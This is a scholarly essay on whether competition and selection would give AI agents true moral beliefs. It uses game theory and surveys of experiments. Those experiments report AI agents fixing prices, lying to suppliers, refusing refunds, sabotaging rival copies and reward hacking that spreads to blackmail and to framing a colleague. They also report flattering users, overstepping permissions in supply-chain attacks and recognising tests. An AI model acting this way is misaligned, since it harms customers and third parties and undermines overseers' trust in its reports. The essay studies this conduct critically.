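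Wielenberg's version needs only the faculties that confer rights, so it does not matter whether the selection criterion is good. Wielenberg's list, quoted by the blogger Richard Carrier, a critic, covers any being that can reason, suffer, experience happiness, tell right from wrong, choose between them and set goals for itself. Such a being has obligations and rights, including rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. The list does not mention biology, so an AI agent with all these faculties would have the same rights as a person.

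Wielenberg's guarantee that nobody can be wrong in believing "I have rights" is weaker for AI. A language model might acquire that belief, or something close enough to it, by reading millions of people who asserted their rights. The belief would then come from their faculties rather than the model's own. A program that only prints "I have rights" is not a counterexample, because it believes nothing.

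A machine may also have some of the faculties on Wielenberg's list without the others. To believe that it has rights, an agent needs concepts and the ability to reason. It may not need the ability to suffer or be happy, which Wielenberg includes among the things that make the belief true. Evolution gave people all of these faculties, so anyone who can ask whether they have rights can also suffer. An agent selected for compute or test scores might reason, plan and set goals, but feel nothing. If it concluded that it had rights, it would have the faculties needed to form the belief but lack some of those that Wielenberg counts as jointly sufficient to make it true.

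Training can cause the opposite mistake, where an agent with every faculty on the list sincerely denies that it has rights. Developers largely decide how a model answers questions about itself, and buyers may prefer an assistant that denies having interests. Wielenberg's account extends to AI agents only if their beliefs about their rights come from the faculties that ground those rights. If the beliefs come from training on what to say, the agents would hold them whether or not they had the faculties.

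Where third-factor defences extend to AI agents, they cover few of the beliefs we would most like those agents to have. An agent that satisfied Wielenberg's list would have obligations as well as rights, but it might not know about its obligations, just as slave owners did not know about theirs. Korman and Locke observe that third-factor replies differ in the range of moral beliefs they are meant to vindicate, and the versions that depend least on what selection favours, Wielenberg's and Skarsaune's, mainly support an agent's beliefs about itself.

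The table applies each bridge claim to each criterion. Brosnan's column covers only whether success by each criterion would promote well-being, not how much the agents would cooperate.

| Criterion | Enoch: survival is at least somewhat good | Skarsaune: pleasure is usually good for the one who feels it | Brosnan: what promotes well-being is good | Wielenberg: certain faculties confer rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
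| Market share | Holds in part. Selling well is good where buyers can judge the agent and leave it, and outsiders do not pay for the harm. | Holds for a sentient agent that enjoys selling, but only for its own good. Customers can reward a show of feeling as easily as the real thing. | Holds under the same conditions as Enoch's, and mainly for people with money to spend. | Holds if the agent has the faculties. What it says about its rights may only reflect what buyers like to hear. |
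| Compute | Fails. Compute is good only if the agent uses it well, so the claim assumes the good values it should explain. | Holds for a sentient agent that enjoys gaining compute. Selection may remove feeling if feeling uses processors that could work on growth. | Fails. Processors serve well-being or harm it, and agents that spend them on others may grow more slowly. | Uncertain. Gaining compute rewards reasoning and planning, which may exist without the capacity to suffer or be happy. |
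| Test scores | Fails. A score only indicates ability, less reliably as developers tune agents to the test, and ability serves any end. | Holds for a sentient agent that enjoys solving the problems. Feeling affects selection only if it improves the answers. | Fails for most tests, which give no credit for making people better off. | Uncertain. Tests reward reasoning, and training can supply the answers to questions about rights. |

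## Whether competition among AI agents would favour cooperation, and whether that is enough

Brosnan's reply fails for compute and for most test scores because neither criterion rewards an agent for making people better off. But agents that compete for customers or processors also have to deal with one another, and those that deal well with others may be the ones that win. A realist could then argue as follows:

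1. When many agents compete, those that cooperate do better than those that don't.
2. Cooperation lasts only among agents that keep their word, share the gains fairly and punish cheats.
3. Honesty, fairness and the punishment of cheats make up much of morality.
4. So competition will give AI agents much of morality.

If this is right, it does not matter much whether market share or compute is good. Cooperation makes those who take part better off, which would explain both why AI agents came to approve of it and why it is good.

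### Millidge's argument

The AI researcher Beren Millidge defended a version of this view in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He was answering the fear that when trillions of AI agents compete for resources, those that care about anything besides growth will lose, until no values are left. He replied that human values came out of competition at least as harsh. A cooperating group is much stronger than the same individuals fighting each other, so competition favoured affection and friendship, which make people help partners in trouble, and anger, which makes them punish cheats. Societies then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, justice and charity. Cooperation has evolved independently many times, so Millidge thinks a society of AI agents might arrive at similar values.

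He does not expect one ruthless type to take over, either. When a type becomes common, its rivals gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Many kinds of plankton coexist, for example, even though they compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean.

Millidge thinks that cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The agents must have roughly equal power, so that several of them can restrain one. They must gain more from dealing with each other than from fighting. They must meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved, and be able to communicate. Cheating must be possible, since many of our values exist to prevent it. The agents must also have limited computing power. People cannot work out the consequences of every theft, so they rely on the rule "do not steal", which sums up what usually happens to thieves. An agent that could work out the consequences each time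 would not need the rule.

He doubts that AI agents will meet all these conditions. One agent may become far stronger than the others. Agents may be able to inspect each other's internal workings, and if that made cheating impossible, they would not need to value honesty. Two agents might merge instead of trading. An agent that wants only paper clips has little to exchange with one that wants only staplers, whereas people want many things and can usually strike a bargain. Agents with locust values, which want only growth, would be equally poor partners. And some agents may be clever enough to keep calculating the best moment to cheat, even if they always conclude that they should wait.

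Millidge points out that some of these differences could also make AI agents more cooperative than people. Agents that never forget a betrayal and can read each other's code have strong reasons to treat each other well. But in that case he predicts cooperation, not necessarily the values that accompany it in humans.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the first step of the argument with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player who expects to play only once does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3.

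Now suppose that after every round there is a probability p of another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p).

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which comes to

5 + p / (1 − p).

If p is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, which means p is at least one half. At exactly one half, both choices are worth 6. At 90%, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting only 14. Cooperation with more forgiving players requires a higher chance of another round. Against someone who copies your last move, alternating between defecting and cooperating does better than always cooperating unless p is at least two thirds.

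So selfish players can keep cooperating indefinitely if they are likely to meet again and can remember earlier rounds. But cooperation isn't guaranteed, because permanent defection is also stable. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating.

### Two sellers

Let the players be two AI agents that sell the same product. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other seller. The payoffs are profits, with the same values as before. Together the agents earn 6 a round when both cooperate and 2 when both defect, so cooperating gains them 4. Suppose it costs their buyers 8. Some buyers pay more, and the sellers gain what those buyers lose. Others go without something they would have bought at the lower price, and nobody gains from that.

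This is the same game, so the sellers can keep cooperating if the chance of another round is at least one half. They also need the virtues in the second step of the argument, because each has to stick to the agreed price, accept a fair share of the market and punish undercutting. But this cooperation is a cartel, and each round of it leaves people 4 worse off overall, even if the sellers' profits count as much as the buyers' money.

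An agent in this market might come to believe that it is wrong to undercut a partner. Agents with this belief hold the price high and earn more than agents in a price war, so people keep and copy them. By Brosnan's bridge claim, though, the high price is bad because it reduces well-being. The high price that helps the belief spread therefore also makes it false.

Buyers can punish a greedy seller by leaving only if another seller charges less, which a cartel is meant to prevent. This weakens the objection that buyers are partners too because sellers deal with them repeatedly.

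### What language-model agents have done with prices

Language models have formed cartels like this in simulated markets. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues that several later ones build on, language-model sellers soon charged more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them about coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that small changes in the wording of the sellers' instructions affected how high prices went, and that their written plans suggested concern about price wars.

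Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

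Cartels formed only under some conditions. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets in which two sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one won all the customers. Ordinary learning programs, which adjust their prices by trial and error, usually ended up charging little more than cost. Language-model sellers kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round. They drifted towards competitive prices when they saw only summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices to draw from once every 25 rounds. Memory of how others behaved, which is one of Millidge's conditions for the evolution of good values, was therefore part of the set-up in which buyers did worst.

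Patience also helps cartels, as one would expect from the calculation with p. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient agents held prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents weakened this collusion, but a difference in model size was not enough, because the larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also finds that mixing different models does not reliably break up a cartel.

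In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tried three remedies on sellers that used DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Subtracting expected damages for collusion from the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to that level. Adding a new competitor that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. Changing what was profitable therefore worked better than telling the agents how to behave.

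In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench Arena, AI agents operate rival vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway. It also broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Vending Times (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. These agents cooperated enough to raise prices but were not reliably honest, even with each other.

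Claude Opus 5.5, the next version, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. It faced different rivals, but the rules still rewarded high prices, so the change probably came from the model. Developers can apparently make an agent refuse to join a cartel. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games against Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 without colluding.

These experiments show what trained models do when told to make money, but they involved no selection among agents. A shopkeeper choosing a pricing agent will look at the profits it brings in, and shoppers have no say in the choice. If agents that keep prices high earn more, shopkeepers have a reason to keep using them and competing shopkeepers have a reason to copy them.

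### Cooperation under selection

Other experiments bear more directly on whether competition favours cooperation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 well-known strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these, and sometimes better. They did not defect first, they retaliated, and they were willing to forgive. These are roughly the traits that the second step of the argument predicts.

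Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, added selection to the same game, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Four recent models wrote strategies with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude. In simulated populations of twelve agents, those with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied in place of others, until all twelve shared one attitude. When the populations began with four agents of each kind, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style, and the neutral attitude narrowly led in the other two. Even when eight of the twelve agents began as aggressive, aggression took over less often than its initial majority would predict.

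Mistakes weakened this result. When each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, aggression gained ground in every combination. When there was also an aggressive majority at the start, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs.

Aggressive strategies often benefited when models criticised and rewrote their own strategies. The payoff gap between aggression and cooperation narrowed for all four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs in which aggression took over rose from 2% to 23% with an even start, and from 12% to 59% with an aggressive majority. This fits Millidge's doubt about clever agents, although the shares for GPT-5.4 Mini rose by only a few percentage points.

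Players can tell who cheated in a game of two, but this is harder in a large group, as *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* illustrates. It simulates 512 users who instruct their assistants to be either collective-minded or selfish, and who copy successful assistants. The assistants play one of three games in groups of 4 or 64, and they learn how many players cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. In the public goods game, players can put a unit into a common pot, which doubles and is shared equally. In the collective risk game, all players benefit if at least half contribute to preventing a disaster. In the common resource game, they harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much.

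| Game | Groups of 4: collective-minded users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective-minded users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is measured on a scale from the worst total the group could have reached (0%) to the best (100%). Group size matters because, in the public goods game for example, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of 4 but about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups can also consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and these cooperators then do so well that others copy them.

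Results also vary by model. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes. Agents could give to one another over ten generations, and the better-off half survived each time. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models tended to rewrite strategies in one direction, whatever selection favoured.

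The clearest sign of progress comes from an experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of a model incompatible jobs. Each had to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage each other, for instance by locking accounts or killing processes. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. In some runs the truce came only after one agent had locked the others out.

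The first step of the argument therefore holds for agents that meet repeatedly in small groups, recognise one another and seldom make mistakes. Institutions can extend cooperation to larger groups, as courts and reputations do among people. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose or court to appeal to.

### Weaker partners

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has a reason to cooperate with someone only if losing that person's cooperation would cost more than cheating gains. Suppose an AI agent deals with a person on the terms above. If the agent cheats, the person stops cooperating, and the agent then gets x a round, either by doing the work itself or by finding another partner. The same calculation as before shows that cooperating pays only if the chance of another round is at least

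2 / (5 − x).

This threshold is one half when x is 1, as in the original game, two thirds when x is 2, and four fifths when x is 2.5. When x reaches 3, the agent can do as well without the person as with her, and cheating pays unless the game is certain to go on for ever. As AI agents get better at replacing human work, x rises, so a person who was a valuable partner can become a poor one even if she hasn't changed.

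People can also keep x low by switching an agent off, fining its owner or refusing to buy from it. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping people benefits a lineage because humans support it after breakdowns, but only while the lineage cannot easily restore itself. Humans would then remain partners because of the power they still had.

In the discussion published with Millidge's talk, one critic pointed out that competition produced cooperation among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. Another worried that people often cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them, and that selfish agents which copy themselves quickly would exploit this. A participant granted in reply that cooperation might be common among AI agents without including humans.

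Millidge hopes that coalitions will help. An agent may be stronger than any other agent but weaker than all the others together, so if most agents have decent values, they have a reason to unite against one that doesn't. He also suggests linking human brains more directly to AI systems, so that people can take part. The coalition proposal depends on most agents already having decent values, which is what the argument from competition was supposed to explain.

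Unequal beings sometimes treat each other well. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk from July 2025 in which the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the relation between parents and children as a model. Parents care for infants who can neither repay nor punish them. But selection favoured parental care because children carry on their parents' line, and humans are not the descendants of AI agents. If AI agents cared for us in this way, something other than competition between them would have to explain it. Duvenaud, who helped to organise the workshop, said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which advanced AI respects human interests.

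### Useful cooperation and caring about others

The third step of the argument is that honesty, fairness and punishing cheats make up much of morality. This is true of human morality partly because of people's motives for doing these things. Someone may visit a friend in hospital because she cares about him, or because he will one day be able to give her a job. She may behave the same way in either case until he can no longer offer her a job.

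One of Millidge's critics uses this distinction to argue that competition would give AI agents only the second, instrumental kind of friendship. Evolution gave people a concern for their friends that continues after the friendship stops being useful. A habit that someone adopts because it works is much more fragile. For example, a child who learns to ask his parents for a lift stops asking when he can drive. Agents that can plan could treat cooperation the same way, and would not need great intelligence to notice when it was no longer useful. The third-factor reply applies only to creatures that come to value what selection favours. An agent that merely calculates that honesty is useful does not believe that honesty is good, so the reply has no such belief to vindicate.

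A realist who argues that cooperation is good in itself, whatever the motive, must say this even of the cartel, or of a gang that shares its loot fairly, which is hard to believe. Even if their loyalty has some value, it doesn't make what they do right. Another of Millidge's critics observes that companies have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful to us, but that a world containing only companies would be dead. If AI agents feel nothing, cooperation among them is good only when it benefits somebody else.

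Competition therefore does not reliably select for the kind of cooperation Brosnan's reply needs, which benefits outsiders too. Brosnan relies on reflection to widen a morality that is too narrow, but reflection can do this only for someone who already helps others because they suffer. An agent that keeps its agreements because it would lose out by breaking them could reason just as carefully and find a reason to treat buyers fairly only where it would lose out by cheating them.

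## What AI systems have done when selected or rewarded for success

If the arguments so far are right, rewarding AI agents for sales, approval or test scores will make them behave well only where good behaviour improves those measures. Researchers have begun to test this, and in 2025 OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a test on its customers.

These tests are far smaller in scale than the process that shaped our ancestors. Most train a model for a single round, after it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and none follows many competing lineages over time. They also record what models do and say, which is weak evidence about what the models believe to be right, if they believe anything.

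### Winning over buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to please an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and another language model judged them by playing twenty people with different personalities. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second method, the writing model also learned to predict their comments on both versions.

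The test compared the trained models with the same models before training, on 1,024 new products, candidates and stories. The models had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked their messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table gives the share of messages in which GPT-4o found a problem, before and after training by the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
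|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made the models more popular in all three tasks, and their conduct got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. Qwen's disinformation in posts nearly tripled, but most other changes were small. Llama, for example, made false claims in about 27 of its 1,024 sales pitches, up from about 23. In their abstract, El and Zou call this a 14% rise in deceptive marketing and pair it with a 6.3% gain in sales. But the sales gain comes from the first training method, under which Llama's false claims rose by only 5.7%.

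Lying also explains very little of Llama's success. After the second method, Llama won about 56% of contests against the untrained version, a gain of nearly six percentage points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a lost sale into a sale, these pitches would account for only about a third of one point. Most of the gain must have come from pitches in which GPT-4o found nothing false, though it may have missed subtler exaggeration. One trained version described a watch case as made of "high-quality materials", and another described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention.

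It is also unclear whether the audience's choices caused all of the false claims. After training with the first method, Qwen made false claims in 1.4% of its pitches, up from 0.9%, but its sales barely increased. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. A comparison with models trained on versions picked at random would have shown how much of the rise came from training itself.

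Llama's posts are the exception, since they became more accurate as they became more popular. Before training, Llama put disinformation in almost five times as many posts as Qwen, but afterwards the two rates were close. The simulated readers may have preferred a moderate amount of embellishment, in which case training to please them would have raised Qwen's rate and lowered Llama's. With only two models, the convergence may be chance, but we should expect it if the audience's preferences determine whether selection makes posts more or less accurate.

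Simulated shoppers may not behave like real ones, so El and Zou also showed people 925 pairs of pitches written by Llama before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 pairs (56.2%), almost exactly the same share as the simulated shoppers. This supports the gain in sales, but the test didn't measure how people would have reacted if they had known which claims were false.

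### Approval and rankings

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, accidentally made it flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by scoring their responses on several signals, such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and adjusting the model towards responses that score well. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers.

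Before releasing the update, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and ran its standard tests of the model's behaviour, which looked good. It had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. OpenAI therefore used users' approval both as part of the training objective and as the criterion for choosing which version to release.

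The company's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery, but it gave no figures. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It has since promised to hold back any version that behaves like this, even when user tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, it also promised to train the model explicitly away from flattery. So users' approval spread a bad trait, and people who thought it was bad removed it, which is how Boudry and Friederich expect breeding to work. But the flattery was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to notice within a weekend, and milder flattery might have lasted much longer.

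Choosing among finished models can mislead people even if none of the models was trained on approval. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a developer could test many versions there in private and publish only the one with the highest score. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of direct comparisons.

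The versions need not differ much to produce this advantage. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of about 27 points is enough. The winner's advantage may come only partly from better answers. The simulation measured scores, so it doesn't show whether the winner would be more or less honest than the rest.

### Learning to cheat on tests

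Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. A model that does this on a coding problem delivers a program that doesn't work, which is a limited harm. The bigger worry is that being rewarded for cheating will teach the model something more general.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran or writing the expected answers into the code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. For comparison, Jose and Stastny trained other copies with the loopholes closed.

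They then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misconduct. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could get its role expanded by inventing a legal violation and blaming a human colleague for it. An automated auditor also put the models through 101 other scenarios. Averaged over all these measures, the cheating models behaved worse than the copies trained without loopholes, and their behaviour began to worsen at about the time they learned to cheat.

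Jose and Stastny prevented this by adding a sentence to the training instructions saying, for example, that cheating counted as good behaviour in this case. The models still cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The tests rewarded the same actions with and without the added sentence, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. Jose and Stastny think the model had presumably learned from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. On their account, rewarding it for cheating made it more like the sort of character who cheats, unless the instructions gave the cheating an innocent meaning.

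Before training the model to cheat, the researchers also tried to change what it thought of cheating by having it read about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, kept to this view in debates and when the researchers challenged it, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after the same training, models that had read the documents behaved worse than those that had not. They scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

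The model's stated opinion of cheating had changed, but whatever connected cheating with its other behaviour had not changed in the same way. This is a problem for learning an agent's moral beliefs by asking about them.

In a further experiment, the documents described cheating models as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. Cheating on tests had not previously affected how often the model gave reasons based on consequences for its answers to ethical questions, but after reading these documents and learning to cheat, it gave them much more often. So a reward for passing tests can change how a model reasons about ethics, in a direction that depends on what the model has read. No moral fact about consequences played any part in this change, and passing the tests did not make the new view true.

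Other researchers have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny followed up a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated that experiment in 2026 and found some of the bad behaviour, but telling the models that cheating was acceptable made no measurable difference. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models that had learned to cheat on code. Both scored 0% on the main test of misconduct, as did the models that had not learned to cheat. The cheating did cause some other misbehaviour, and in one of the two cheating models it strengthened an internal pattern that the researchers associate with a toxic character.

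Cheating on tests can therefore worsen a model's behaviour elsewhere, but the size of the effect varies with the model and the tests, and developers can sometimes prevent it.

### Running a business for profit

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests a single agent, unlike the competitive market simulations described earlier. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints, and its score is its final bank balance. The newspaper BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise that balance.

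As in the pricing experiments, nobody copies the winning agents, but the results show what sort of agent an owner would get by choosing the most profitable. The table gives average final balances and the conduct that Andon Labs and TechRepublic report.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
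| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids from suppliers, ignored complaints that called for refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Used deceptive practices such as price cartels and lies about refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In cases like this, lying plainly saves money, so an owner who judged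 the model only by its balance would be rewarding the lie.

But an owner who chose the most profitable model would have picked Astra, the only one in the table that never lied. This is the best evidence so far that competition can favour an honest agent. Astra's advantage is narrow, though, because it costs $810 a year to run and GPT-6 Sol costs $104. After these fees, Astra makes about $14,700 and GPT-6 Sol about $14,300. A modest rise in Astra's fees would make GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, more profitable.

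It is also hard to tell what Astra's honesty contributed, because the models differ in ability too, and a very capable model may not need to lie. Comparing models from the same developer helps a little. GPT-6 Sol made one and a half times as much as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it is the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs has seen lie to suppliers. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this Claude model dropped most of the deceptive tactics of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but performed worse. Opus 5.5, which gave up price-fixing, made less than Opus 5, but the difference of about $1,900 is no larger than the uncertainty in Opus 5's average. These comparisons suggest that misconduct may be profitable, but the versions differ in many other ways. A better test would run one model twice, once with instructions that rule out lying.

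Newer models have not steadily become more honest. Earlier in 2026, Opus 4.6 made $8,017, partly by deception, while Google's Gemini 3 made $5,478 and GPT-5.2 made $3,591. Opus 4.8 behaved better. Then, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 returned to the old tactics. It planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies in order to control the competitor's prices, and it falsely told a supplier that another distributor was offering less. Developers changed these models' training between versions, so the sequence reflects their choices at least as much as any pressure from buyers.

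### Honest in one test, dishonest in another

Developers seem to think that customers want well-behaved agents. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the model as the company's most aligned, meaning that it best follows what people intend, and says customers can delegate work to it with more confidence. The announcement also describes a test of whether models given difficult or impossible tasks go beyond the target they have permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. If buyers choose agents for results like this, selection for market share will favour agents that stay within their permissions.

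The same model did much worse in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that Astra created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated software projects. No real systems were affected. An agent that is honest with suppliers and stays within its permissions in one company's test can evidently still deceive people when its task is different, and a customer who relied on the vending machine results would not know this.

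Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 identified its environment as Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, because the simulation does include suppliers who cheat or close down. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

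An agent that suspects it is being tested could seem better or worse than it is. It may behave better because it thinks examiners are watching, or it may lie to a supplier because it thinks the supplier doesn't exist and sees no harm in the lie.

Andon Labs has started to replace the simulated customers with real ones. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up businesses and compete to make the most profit. They have offered funeral programmes, translations and calls from Santa, among other things. In December 2026, all fifteen of the businesses it listed were losing money, between $18 and $503 each. Together they had made only twelve sales, so real buyers have had little influence so far on which agents succeed.

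## Other grounds for expecting good values in selected AI agents

An optimist could accept that rewarding AI agents for profits or test scores sometimes makes them behave badly, and still expect such agents to end up with good values. The simplest case for this view, realist optimism about selected AI values, runs as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or feels about them.
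2. Natural selection left human beings with roughly reliable moral beliefs.
3. Selection shapes AI agents too.
4. So AI agents will have roughly reliable moral beliefs.
5. They will act on those beliefs.

A third-factor reply, if it works, supports step 2, but step 4 does not follow. On the third-factor account, selection gave us true beliefs because it favoured good things, such as survival or helpful cooperation. Selection can favour almost anything, so the optimist has to add that the criterion for selecting AI agents is also linked to value. This is plausible for market share where buyers can judge an agent and outsiders are not harmed, but not for compute or most test scores. Competition may favour cooperation, but agents can cooperate in ways that harm other people.

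### Knowing what is right and doing it

Step 5 could fail even if step 4 were true, because a man can believe that he ought to visit his mother yet stay at home every Sunday.

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, identify an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI system would also be a more moral one. This is plausible, since people who reason well in general should also reason better about morality. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence, because the exceptions included the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a deeper connection, in which learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning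 to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. It concerns what an agent wants, whatever the agent understands. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

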